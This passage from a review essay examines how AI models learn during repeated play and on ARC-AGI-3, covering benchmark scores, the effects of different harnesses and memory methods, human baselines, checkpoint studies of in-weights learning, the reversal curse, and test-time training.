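All eleven models improved with repeated play. Three of them also played in a simpler harness that carried nothing over between episodes. There, the scores of Kimi K3 and GPT-5 Mini changed by at most 0.3 points, so the games don't simply become easier. Opus 5's score fell by 5.1 points, which suggests that its gains with memory may understate what it learned.

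Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest scores, while Qwen 3.8 Max has the largest gain and the steepest slope. The rankings differ mainly because Qwen started lower. If each model progressed at an even pace, Opus 5.5 went from about 50 in its early episodes to about 72 in its late ones, and Qwen went from about 38 to 64. Opus 5.5 also had less room to improve. Its gain is about 46% of the distance from its early scores to 100, compared with 41% for Qwen, so the normalised measure used in *Continual Learning Bench* would rank Opus 5.5's gain above Qwen's.

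The results don't establish that Qwen was the better learner. Neither measure of improvement includes what a model learns during its first episode, and Qwen's lead of 2.2 points in gain is too small to be reliable, with a standard error of about 3.4 points based on the variation between trials. Opus 5.5 was clearly the better player of these games, leading by 9.9 points in average score with a standard error of about 2.3.

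The ranking applies to models run in OpenCode, and the choice of harness can matter more than the choice of model. GPT-5.6 Sol had an average peak of 57.0 in OpenCode and 74.3 in Codex, its developer's own harness. Opus 5's average peak rose from 74.5 in OpenCode to 81.8 in Claude Code, higher than any score in the table.

### Raw histories or written lessons

*Learn2Play Bench* also compares six ways of handling experience, using Kimi K3, Opus 5 and GPT-5 Mini. One keeps nothing between episodes. Memory puts the full record of earlier episodes into the input. The other four process the record first. Reflexion writes short lessons after each episode, ReasoningBank extracts reusable pieces of reasoning, EvoTest rewrites the agent's instructions and a program that tracks the game's state, and Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) turns successful episodes into procedures.

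With Kimi K3, raw histories did best or tied for best on all four measures. Their gain was 16.9 points, compared with 14.8 for Reflexion, 8.3 for ReasoningBank, 4.8 for AWM and 1.8 for EvoTest. The small lead over Reflexion could be chance, but the leads over the other three are hard to explain by variation between trials.

With Opus 5, raw histories led on none of the measures. EvoTest had the highest peak and average scores, ReasoningBank the largest gain, and Reflexion the steepest slope. GPT-5 Mini had its best average score with raw histories and its best peak score with Reflexion. Averaged over the three models, raw histories led in average score, gain and slope, but not in peak score.

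One run of GemForge shows how a summary can do harm. Opus 5 with EvoTest tried to combine jade with opal and got worthless slag. Its rewritten instructions then banned combining any gems from the second or third tier, which ruled out combinations it had never tried. It scored 83 out of a possible 791 in each of the last three episodes. A raw history would have shown that the rule was based on one failure.

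But raw histories don't prevent this mistake. In OpenCode, Opus 5 still had access to its earlier play, yet after one combination failed, it concluded that it should never combine third-tier gems. It then repeated a plan worth 426 points. The decisive error in both runs was generalising from a single result.

The value of a written lesson seems to depend on which model writes and reads it, though three models are too few to say how. On the re-shuffled games, Opus 5's average peak was 75.5 with Reflexion and 65.5 with raw histories, while on the fixed games the two were about equal. This fits the idea that lessons might help more when situations change, because a lesson can state a rule without the details of one episode. But Kimi K3 did slightly better with raw histories on the re-shuffled games, by 70.7 to 66.8.

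AWM was consistently weak. With Opus 5, its average peak was 50.7, compared with 53.4 when the model kept nothing. AWM learns only from successes, but in games with hidden rules, a rejected dish can be as informative as an accepted one.

Cost may also determine which method people use in practice. For Opus 5, an episode cost about $3.09 with raw histories, compared with $0.79 with Reflexion, because the harness sends the growing record with every action. Opus 5 and Kimi K3 reached higher peaks in OpenCode, which lets the model decide when to review earlier feedback, do a calculation or check a plan, than with any of the six methods. GPT-5 Mini did far worse in OpenCode than with any of the six, including the one without memory, so this freedom may help only models that can use it well.

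### Knowing the rules without planning around them

A model can learn a game's rules correctly and still fail to plan ahead with them. In Haunted Inn, the player assigns guests to rooms and has to discover which arrangements are dangerous. In one run, Opus 5 correctly recorded that actors can't stay next to scholars and that guests with lanterns can't have the room with the mirror. But it then gave each arriving guest any room that was safe at that moment, and no safe room was left when the last actor arrived.

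Opus 5 knew all the rules of the inn, but it treated each guest as a separate problem, even though an early choice could use up a room that only a later guest would need. In the next episode, it wrote that it should reserve rooms in advance, and it changed how it assigned them. Its score rose from 100 to 115 out of an estimated 200, but the guests were also different, so the new plan is better evidence of learning than the higher score. The run shows that a model can learn rules before it learns to plan with them, but not how often models fail to learn to plan.

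Models also differed in whether they learned why something worked. In one run of Poisoner, GPT-5 Mini served the first dish on the menu at every banquet in three of its five episodes, even though the king had both accepted and rejected dishes from that position. Kimi K3 compared the accepted dishes, concluded that sourness didn't matter, and then tested saltiness.

The researchers also had agents play ten re-shuffled games with the same situation in every episode. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.90 points per episode when the situation repeated and by 2.23 when it changed. Opus 5's improvement fell much less, from 4.10 to 3.51. In the tenth episode of SynergyCorp, a game about pleasing a series of bosses, Opus 5 used a link it had learned between the objects on a boss's desk and the actions that boss preferred. It scored 137, the maximum. Sonnet 5 tested each new boss from scratch and scored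 67.

Sonnet 5 therefore looked like a faster learner than Opus 5 on the games with repeating situations. Much of what Sonnet 5 learned seems to have been about particular situations.

### Which people, and on what terms

The three studies reach different conclusions about people partly because they recruited, paid and selected them differently:

| | Wang and colleagues | Epoch AI | *Learn2Play Bench* |
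|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 8 students | 15 recruits, of whom 2 dropped out | 21 to 30 students per game |
| Pay | $10 for 20 rounds | $30 an hour, plus up to 50% for high scores | A payment, plus rewards for the highest scores |
| Human figure compared with models | Every participant | Average and best participant | Best one, three or five players of each game |

The choice of which people to compare with agents matters most in *Learn2Play Bench*. The best student in each game had an average peak of 84.3, higher than any agent's. But this figure can combine a different person for every game, each chosen for a high score. Across all students, the average peak was 43.6 and the average gain was 10.4 points, both lower than those of every model in the table except GPT-5 Mini.

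Picking the best of a large group raises the result even if everyone is equally skilled. If the peaks of 25 such players varied by luck around 43.6, with a standard deviation of 20, the best would reach about 83 on average. Real players differ in skill, so luck may not explain the whole result. But the agents had no comparable advantage, because each agent's figure averages three trials, including the bad ones.

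Selecting people by their peak scores also favours those with little left to learn. The chosen player of PrimordialSoup, a game about chemical reactions, got the maximum score from the first episode onward. Across all the games, the best students averaged 53.5, compared with 61.0 for Opus 5.5, and gained about as much as the leading models. The main evidence that people learn better is the students' steeper slope and high peaks.

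The researchers suggest that people reached these peaks by exploring more. On the fixed games, consecutive series of actions had an average similarity of 0.54 for the top three students and 0.66 for agents using Opus 5. After a drop in score, the students set a new personal best in the next episode 33% of the time and the agents 22% of the time. The second comparison is weak because it includes only 39 drops by students. The students were also chosen by their peaks, which makes new bests more likely, and some of the agents remembered nothing between episodes.

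Incentives and tools also differed. Wang and colleagues' students earned a flat fee, so they had no financial reason to try harder. In Epoch AI's study, a participant could work for up to 60 hours and earn $1,800, plus bonuses for scoring at least 10 and at least 15. In *Learn2Play Bench*, students could not use code, while agents could write programs to work out the hidden rules of a game called Model Auditor. The two best students at that game had stopped testing the system by the last episode, perhaps because they were tired, bored or confident that they understood it.

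Rewards for high scores also encourage students to experiment in their early games, which can make later improvement look larger. Epoch AI let its human participants stop early if they announced in advance that their next two playthroughs would be scored, but models could not choose when to be scored. Comparing how much experience players need, instead of their final scores, can also change whether people or models do better. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

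Ou's finding that models now learn from practice "almost as much as humans" is hard to interpret precisely. Epoch AI recruited participants through its researchers' networks, and their experience with the game varied. Those who already knew it had less to learn, which lowers the average human learning score. But two other factors could raise that average: people could still use the card that is now banned, and their learning scores start from early playthroughs that didn't count. Testing a new group of beginners without the card would make the comparison much clearer.

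## ARC-AGI-3 and the actions needed to learn a new environment

ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a system needs to work out an unfamiliar game and win it the first time. This is an earlier stage of learning than the one measured by repeated play, which shows how much a system improves at a game it has already played. ARC-AGI-3 is the third test in a series based on Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills.

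### Static puzzles and their lookalikes

ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025) consist of static puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds to solve a typical ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and five minutes to solve one from ARC-AGI-2. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, kept the official puzzles private so that models could not memorise the answers. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation argues that this protection no longer works when the private puzzles closely resemble the public ones. A developer can have a model generate similar puzzles and solve them, check the solutions automatically, and train on the successful reasoning, until millions of examples cover nearly every kind of puzzle. The foundation believes that this has happened, deliberately or not. As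 evidence, it quotes reasoning by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which correctly called colour 3 green and colour 6 magenta although the prompt never gave ARC's colour code. This shows that the model was trained on ARC material, but not that it was trained on millions of similar puzzles.

### A game without instructions

An ARC-AGI-3 environment is a turn-based game on a 64-by-64 grid with up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo the last move or select a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The player has to try something, see what changes, guess the goal and plan how to reach it.

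Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones combine what the player should have learned so far. In an invented example, the first level requires pushing a block onto a mark, the second adds a gate that opens only for red blocks, and the third requires repainting a block before pushing it through the gate. A player who forgot how the gate works would have to rediscover it.

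The designers tried to limit how much a player's prior knowledge would help. The games rely only on basic ideas, such as that objects persist, that shapes have an inside and an outside, that things fall, and that some things pursue goals. They contain no letters, numbers, pictures of real objects or conventions such as green for "go".

The designers checked that games differ from each other by comparing the programs needed to solve them. If two games each need a 1,000-line program, but a single program of 1,000 lines or fewer could solve both, the games are probably too similar. This check only compares ARC-AGI-3 games with one another, so a model may still have trained on something similar from another source. The designers also aimed for levels that random play would win less than once in 10,000 tries, with some leniency for tutorials. Random play wins the first level of one public game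 once in 355 tries.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered it for the benchmark only if at least two of them completed every level on their first attempt. The foundation's statement that people can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all.

ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for an annual contest. The private games are harder than the public ones, and most work differently.

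### How the score is computed

Only moves that affect the game count as actions. A model can reason for as long as it likes between moves at no cost to its score. For each level it completes,

level score = [min(1.15, h ÷ a)]²

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is the human baseline. To find h, the foundation ranks the people who completed the level by their number of actions and takes the middle one, or the slower of the middle two. A level that the model doesn't complete scores 0.

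Later levels count for more. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. For a game with n levels, of which the model completes the first k, the score is the smaller of

(1 + 2 + … + k) ÷ (1 + 2 + … + n)

and

(1 × S₁ + 2 × S₂ + … + n × Sₙ) ÷ (1 + 2 + … + n)

where S₁ is the score on level 1, and so on. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

Suppose an agent takes 40 actions on a level where the baseline is 20. Its level score is (20 ÷ 40)² = 0.25. If it needs twice the baseline on every level, it scores 25% for the game. In a game with five levels, it would score only 10% if it stopped after the third:

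(1 + 2 + 3) × 0.25 ÷ 15 = 0.10

An agent that takes twice the baseline number of actions on the first two levels and matches the baseline on the other three scores 85%. If the two slow levels came last, it would score 55%. The weights therefore favour a system that explores early and then uses what it found.

However, an action limit penalizes some agents that start slowly. The foundation stops an agent that uses five times the median human number of actions on a level. It considers the effect on scores negligible because such an agent would earn only 4% of the level's points anyway. But levels come in a fixed order. An agent that needed six times the human median to understand level 1, and then matched people on levels 2 to 5, would score 94% without the limit, but 0 if being stopped on level 1 also ends its game.

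The formula also allows a perfect score without human-level efficiency on every level. The maximum score for a level is about 132%, because the formula squares the limit of 1.15, although the paper gives the maximum as 115%. An agent that reaches this maximum on the first four levels of a five-level game could take 68% more actions than the baseline on the last level and still score 100% for the game.

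People do not usually score 100% either. Half of those who complete a level need at least as many actions as the baseline, squaring magnifies any shortfall, and people who give up get no credit for the remaining levels. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official records of play that the average human tester scored 48%.

Unlike the gains in earlier sections, this score is not measured against a run without experience. It is evidence of learning only to the extent that the games are new to the system, which is why the foundation hides most of them.

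### From below 1% to 100% in eight months

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best of four leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the semi-private games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives lower scores for the next generation, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July and that Claude Opus 5 soon raised the record to 30.2%.

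ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September: 62.7% with its Standard harness and 99.9% with a harness it calls the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 100.00% on 17 November. According to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, it was the first model to achieve this, using the adapter. The two harnesses rank the leading models differently:

| Model | Standard harness | Highest published score |
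|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100.0% |

The higher figure for Fable 5.2 presumably comes from an adapter too, since it is so far above the Standard score.

Some models that do well on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles still fail at the ARC-AGI-3 games. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scores 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 78.1% and 5.81%. A model that can infer a rule from prepared examples evidently can't always find one by acting, although training on puzzles similar to those in ARC-AGI-2 could also explain some of the gap.

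Entrants to the annual contest must publish their code, and their systems run without internet access, which ARC Prize notes rules out models such as GPT and Claude. Faisal reports that in the results of 4 December, Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%, but nobody claimed its $700,000 grand prize. On ARC-AGI-2, four teams passed the 85% required for that track's grand prize, led by Yi-Chia Chen with 91.25%. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives the best contest score on ARC-AGI-2 a year earlier as 24%.

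A contest score of 72.56% isn't directly comparable with Astra's scores. The contest uses different games, and entrants can design a system specifically for ARC-AGI-3, so the score reflects the designers' understanding of the benchmark as well as the system's ability to learn.

### What the harness let the model remember

The original harness told each model that its entire reply would carry over to the next turn. But models such as GPT-5.6 Sol do much of their reasoning in private before they reply, and the harness discarded this reasoning after every action. Suppose Sol concluded in its private reasoning that only red blocks open the gate, then replied with a move and a brief note that left out this rule. On its next turn, Sol would see the move and the note but would have to work out the rule again.

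The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. One picture of the game has 4,096 cells, so at most 42 pictures fit within that limit. The sixth level of one public game takes about 50 actions, so the start of the level could disappear from the model's input before the model finishes it.

OpenAI reran GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games with two changes. It kept the model's private reasoning from turn to turn, and it compacted old messages instead of deleting them. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and its coding agent, so it didn't devise them for this benchmark. The weights and games were the same in both runs, so the experiment is good evidence that the original harness led to a score that understated Sol's ability to learn. Because OpenAI made both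 changes together, the 25-point gain doesn't show how much each contributed.

ARC Prize now tests some models both ways. In the Standard harness, a model keeps whatever notes it chooses to carry forward through a game. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own software to preserve the model's reasoning, in a form that outsiders can't read, and to compact long conversations. Astra's results on the semi-private games show how much this matters, and roughly how much each run cost:

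| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,000) | 98.4% ($18,000) |
| High | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,000) | 98.4% ($19,000) |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none. But in the Standard harness, the score rose by 24 points between medium and maximum effort, probably because a model without its earlier reasoning has to interpret the game afresh at every move and so benefits from more thinking each time. The adapter's scores also have almost no room to rise. More effort usually lowered the cost, because the model finished games in fewer actions.

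### The case for a common harness

ARC Prize's tests before the launch support its decision to give every model the same simple interface. It hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, then tested the harnesses on games the researchers had not seen. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, which shows that the model could read the grids and play through the interface. On another game it scored 0% with or without the harness, which shows how a harness can encode its designers' solution to certain games without making the model better at learning others.

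That argument is weaker for OpenAI's two settings, which contain no advice about ARC-AGI-3. In replies quoted by The Decoder, Chollet said that harnesses made for the benchmark are not allowed, but that general settings available to every customer are acceptable if the settings and the cost are reported with the results. He also acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when developers use different settings.

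If each developer supplies its own way of preserving experience, a higher score may come from better compaction rather than a better model. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in the Standard harness but trails it by 2 in the highest published scores.

But the Standard harness, though common to all models, favours those that write their conclusions in their replies over those trained to keep them in private reasoning. It partly measures whether a model writes down what it will need later. As with EBR-bench, a low score doesn't show that the model couldn't learn the game. For people using a developer's own product, the adapter is the more realistic test. Publishing both scores, as ARC Prize now does, is better than choosing one.

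Astra is much better than Sol at learning ARC-AGI-3 games in either harness, so the choice of harness doesn't account for all the progress since July. In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games and Astra 99.9% on the harder semi-private ones. News reports often compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which mixes the two harnesses.

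Another approach is to keep a complete record of what the model saw and did, and let the model search it with code instead of putting it all in the input. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won the contest's top paper prize for a system that works this way. The model doesn't have to decide in advance which details will matter, as it does when it writes notes or summaries.

### NVIDIA's 100% on the public games

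In August, NVIDIA (2026) reported that its agent system AVO had raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. NVIDIA originally used AVO to speed up software for its chips. The main agent inspects the situation, plans, acts and evaluates the result. It has tools and a lasting memory, and a separate supervisor monitors it and steps in when it gets stuck. For ARC-AGI-3, NVIDIA kept the same agent and changed the tools and evaluation that connect it to the task.

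AVO completed all 183 levels of the 25 public games. The 30% baseline matches Opus 5's official score of 30.2%, but the foundation says it leaves results on public games off its official leaderboard. If NVIDIA took its baseline from that leaderboard, the two scores come from different games as well as different harnesses. The choice of games can make a large difference. In the original harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones.

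A system can also get a perfect public score without working out the games for itself. The foundation showed this by releasing a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. There is no sign that AVO did anything similar, but anyone who builds a system for these games can study them first. AVO's result shows that Opus 5 can complete the public games efficiently within a capable agent system, but not that the system would raise the score from 30% to 100% on unseen games.

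*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues) describes a similar result with a harness called Schema. The model writes a program that simulates the game, checks the program against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan. Schema scored 99% with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. However, Opus played every game first, Fable replayed those on which Opus scored below 80%, and the higher score counted. The system therefore got a second try at its worst games, which a test of how a system handles an unfamiliar game shouldn't allow.

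### Efficient learning inside one game

The official scores for GPT-6 Astra are stronger evidence, because they come from games the foundation has not published. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that at maximum effort Astra needed 51.7% fewer moves per level on average. ARC Prize found that Astra wrote down a game's workings as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking its state and planning moves.

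Prior training might still explain part of this success. Developers have had the public games since March and could have trained their models on thousands of imitations, as the foundation suspects they did with the earlier puzzles. Such training would help less with the private games, which differ from the public ones, but it could still help. The gap between the harnesses is some evidence that Astra learned during play. A model that already knew the games should score almost as well without its earlier reasoning, but Astra's best score was 37 points lower in the Standard harness. Astra may have learned from training how to investigate such games, then worked out the rules of each one during play.

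Efficiency here also refers only to the number of actions. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $340 per game. The foundation paid its human testers an average of no more than about $21 per attempt, including the bonus for solving a game. By this rough comparison, a person still learns more cheaply than Astra, even though Astra needs fewer actions.

The games are easier to learn from than much of the world because they are deterministic. If a key moves a block once, it will do so again under the same conditions, so one observation can be enough to learn what an action does. In the poker and sales tasks of *Continual Learning Bench*, by contrast, a single result could be luck, and systems sometimes learned the wrong lesson from it. Buntz reports that ARC Prize said near-perfect scores don't prove artificial general intelligence, partly because the games are bounded and deterministic.

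ARC-AGI-3 requires some retention, because later levels depend on earlier ones, but only over a short period. The median human attempt at a game lasted 7.4 minutes, and in the Standard harness a model's notes last only until the end of the game. The designers also deliberately limited what the games have in common. A score of 100% therefore does not show whether a system's fiftieth game goes better than its first, or whether it could return to the first game months later and still know the rules. To find out, evaluators could let a system keep its notes through all 55 semi-private games, have it replay the first few, and compare its action counts with those of a copy that had never played.

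## Measuring learning that changes a model's weights

A model loses what it works out during an ARC-AGI-3 game once the harness discards its notes, but a change to its weights outlasts the session. Researchers study in-weights learning by testing copies of a model that its developers saved during training, or by training a finished model on new material and testing what it can do with that material.

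### Saved copies of a model in training

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) provides 154 checkpoints for each of 16 models. The models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights, and each size has two versions, one of which was trained on text without near-duplicate documents. Models of the same version trained on about 300 billion tokens in the same order, so a researcher can look up exactly what a model trained on between two checkpoints and test the model at both.

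After 65,000 training steps, 45% of the way through training, the Pythia models with at least 2.8 billion weights began to do better on questions whose terms were common in the training text. Smaller models showed little of this link at any point in training. Testing only the finished models would have shown that large and small models differ, but not when the difference arose.

Ordinary training text may state a fact many times in different words, which makes it hard to tell which passage a model learned it from. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, avoided this problem by inventing the facts. They resumed training OLMo, an open model, from checkpoints and added passages about fictional things, such as the Zorgon-Calidus government of Mars. Each passage appeared once, ten times in the same words, or ten times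 in different words, with 100 steps between exposures. After every step, they measured the log probability the model assigned to a key phrase from the passage.

This log probability rose soon after each exposure and fell again while the model trained on other text. Repeated exposures built on what remained of earlier gains. The share of a gain that the model still has t steps after its peak is

retained share = [ℓ(t) − ℓ(before)] ÷ [ℓ(peak) − ℓ(before)]

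where ℓ is the log probability of the phrase. If it rises from −8 to −5 and then slips to −6.5, the model has kept half of the gain.

The retained share fell by about the same amount each time the number of steps since the peak grew tenfold. Chang and colleagues call this a power law, although the formula they fit is logarithmic. At the observed rate, the gain eventually reaches zero. If a fact comes up so rarely that the model loses each gain before the next mention, more training on the same mixture will never teach it. Chang and colleagues use the term "learnability threshold" for the longest gap between mentions at which the model can still learn a fact, and suggest it explains why models know so little about obscure subjects. They estimated the threshold by extending the fitted line, and they expect it to differ between kinds of facts.

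Passages repeated word for word produced larger gains than paraphrases, but those gains faded faster, and after 2,000 steps the two were about equal. The model with 7 billion weights gained more from each exposure than the one with 1 billion. But a checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more per exposure than one trained on 170 billion. This suggests that further training teaches a model more facts but doesn't make it learn new ones faster.

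A model may assign a fact a higher log probability after training and still be unable to state it. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) estimated how much exposure a model needs before it can state a fact, by adjusting the amount of fictional text during training until a measure of the model's knowledge reached a target. Teaching a model with about a billion weights the facts in one text took roughly 0.003% of all the training data, or one token in 33,000.

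Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, traced real facts instead. They trained 12 small models on Wikipedia and recorded every step at which a model read about a given person or thing, even when the text referred to it indirectly, such as "the team" for the Buffalo Bills. The models learned more of the frequently mentioned facts during training, but also forgot more of them. In-weights learning can also interfere with in-context learning. As the link between two names grew stronger in the weights, a contradictory statement in the prompt became less likely to change the model's answer.

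### What the final score leaves out

A benchmark score for a finished model describes only the last checkpoint, so it can miss abilities that the model learned and then partly lost during training. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) tracked a mechanism called induction in *Pythia*'s smallest model. Induction finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. The model's induction score jumped from near zero to 0.93 early in training, then had dropped to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens. Someone who tested only the later checkpoint would think the model had half learned to copy.

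A model can also make progress while its score stays flat. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models on invented biographies that gave each person a birthplace, an employer and four other attributes. The models soon learned which answers were common overall. Their accuracy about individuals then stayed near zero for a long time before rising, and this plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people.

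To find out what happened during the flat stretch, Zucchet and colleagues saved a model's attention patterns, which determine the earlier words it draws on when predicting the next one. They then imposed these patterns on a new model as it trained from scratch. When the patterns came from after the first model's flat stretch, the new model had no flat stretch. The first model had evidently spent that time learning to draw on the person's name, which it needed to do before it could link facts to the name.

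Developers watch a model's average prediction error during training, but this average does not show the order in which abilities appear. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 91 simple tasks to checkpoints of open models with up to 13 billion weights and noted when each model first reached 80% accuracy on each task. The order was similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.81. Copying came first and multi-step arithmetic came late. Models usually learned tasks that combined two skills, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", no earlier than either skill alone, though 22 of 76 such tasks broke this pattern. The models' average prediction error fell smoothly while these abilities appeared at different times.

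The similarity depends on how success is defined. It was much weaker when Liu and colleagues counted a task as learned once a model reached a set fraction of its own best score. The timing can also depend on chance. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compares five small Pythia models, each trained from ten different sets of random starting weights, and finds that some abilities appeared suddenly and at random. Someone who compares two training recipes using one run of each could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the recipe.

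Even within one benchmark, accuracy can improve faster on some questions than on others. In *What Improves During Pretraining?*, Su, Wu and colleagues (2026) used eight models, each trained on web pages collected in a different year, to sort 16,239 benchmark questions by whether the predictability of the question and its answer was stable or varied across the eight models. Other models had about the same accuracy on both groups early in training. By the end, their accuracy was 7.3 points higher on the variable group, on a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 100. The gap shrank to 1.4 points after the fullest adjustment for difficulty, so most of it may be due to the variable group having easier questions.

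Developers use such curves to decide what text to train a model on next. *ZGCM-1* (2026) tested 54 checkpoints of its model over 4.19 trillion tokens of training. The model's abilities were improving at increasingly different rates, so its developers chose a more targeted mixture of text for the next stage. Three of the tests had only 50 questions each, so a single answer changed those scores by two points.

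### Facts that work in only one direction

Checkpoint studies mostly test whether a model has learned what it read. Training a finished model on new facts, known as fine-tuning, makes it easier to test whether the model can also infer what follows from them. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that language models often can't reverse a fact they have learned. A model trained on the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space" may be unable to say who the first woman in space was, although a person who had learned that fact could.

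Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about fictional celebrities, each worded 30 ways. Some facts put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", and others put the name first. They then gave the model descriptions and asked for the names. It was right 96.7% of the time if the description had come first in training, and never if the name had come first. When the name had come first, the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Larger models and more data didn't help.

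Similarly, a model fine-tuned on documents stating that a company writes September as J might fail when asked which month J stands for. An evaluator who tested only how the company writes September would conclude that the model had learned the format.

A similar gap appears with real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given those same parents, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurs in GPT-4's training text, and the model may avoid questions about private individuals.

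The failure comes from how models are trained, and other training methods reduce it. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which has a different training objective from Llama, scored about 80% on one reversal task where Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on text read backwards as well as forwards, keeping names intact, and the models did far better on reversals.

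### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

Models easily reverse a fact that is in their prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) built on this observation in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same material either in its prompt or through fine-tuning, and asked it to choose between possible conclusions.

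On the fictional celebrities, the model was almost always right when its prompt contained the facts and almost always wrong after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model did worse than chance because it always chose names it had learned to give as answers during training.

Other tests used nonsense words to rule out prior knowledge. After reading that "femp are more dangerous than glon", the model had to decide whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. In-context learning had a smaller but still noticeable advantage on these reversals, and a much larger one on syllogisms, where "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" imply that all troff are yomp.

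The most realistic test used 2,200 short articles containing a network of facts about 110 kinds of animals and objects, again disguised with nonsense words. This time, fine-tuning did better than chance on reversals, possibly because the model could also infer the answers from related facts. In-context learning still did better overall, but neither method did well on categories about which the articles gave only one fact.

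Lampinen and colleagues then had a language model write out what followed from the material before fine-tuning Gemini on it. Given "trillips are taller than zax", for example, it could add that zax are shorter than trillips. It also read documents together and wrote conclusions that linked them. Fine-tuning on the original text plus these inferences worked about as well as in-context learning on the celebrity reversals and better on many of the other tests. It even helped with reworded questions about facts already in the original text.

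Fine-tuning a model on inferences drawn in context is a useful way to teach it, but it doesn't make the weight updates themselves generalise better, because the model does the reasoning in context and fine-tuning stores the conclusions. The instructions for writing the inferences included reversals as examples, so the new training text probably stated many of the reversed facts outright.

The comparison covers only one model, from 2024. For the largest datasets, Lampinen and colleagues put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt, because the model performed worse with longer prompts. The advantage of in-context learning may therefore shrink as the material grows.

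### Training on the puzzle in front of it

Test-time training briefly updates a model's weights during the test. A system can rotate or recolour an ARC puzzle's example grids to make more examples, train on them, and then attempt the answer. Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, trace the general idea to work from 1992. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) credits Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman with the first use on ARC that the organisers noticed, in 2023.

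*Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (McGovern, 2025) reports that entries using the method in the 2024 contest raised scores on ARC-AGI-1 from roughly 20–30% to more than 40%. The same approaches scored in the low single digits on the harder ARC-AGI-2 when it came out. The team NVARC won the 2025 contest with 24%, using a system that built on the 2024 winner and also trained on large numbers of artificial puzzles.

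*ARC Prize 2025* attributes the top scores in both years to test-time training, but contest scores don't isolate its effect. The leading method before 2024 was a brute-force search through possible operations, so the newer entries differed from it in much more than weight updates.

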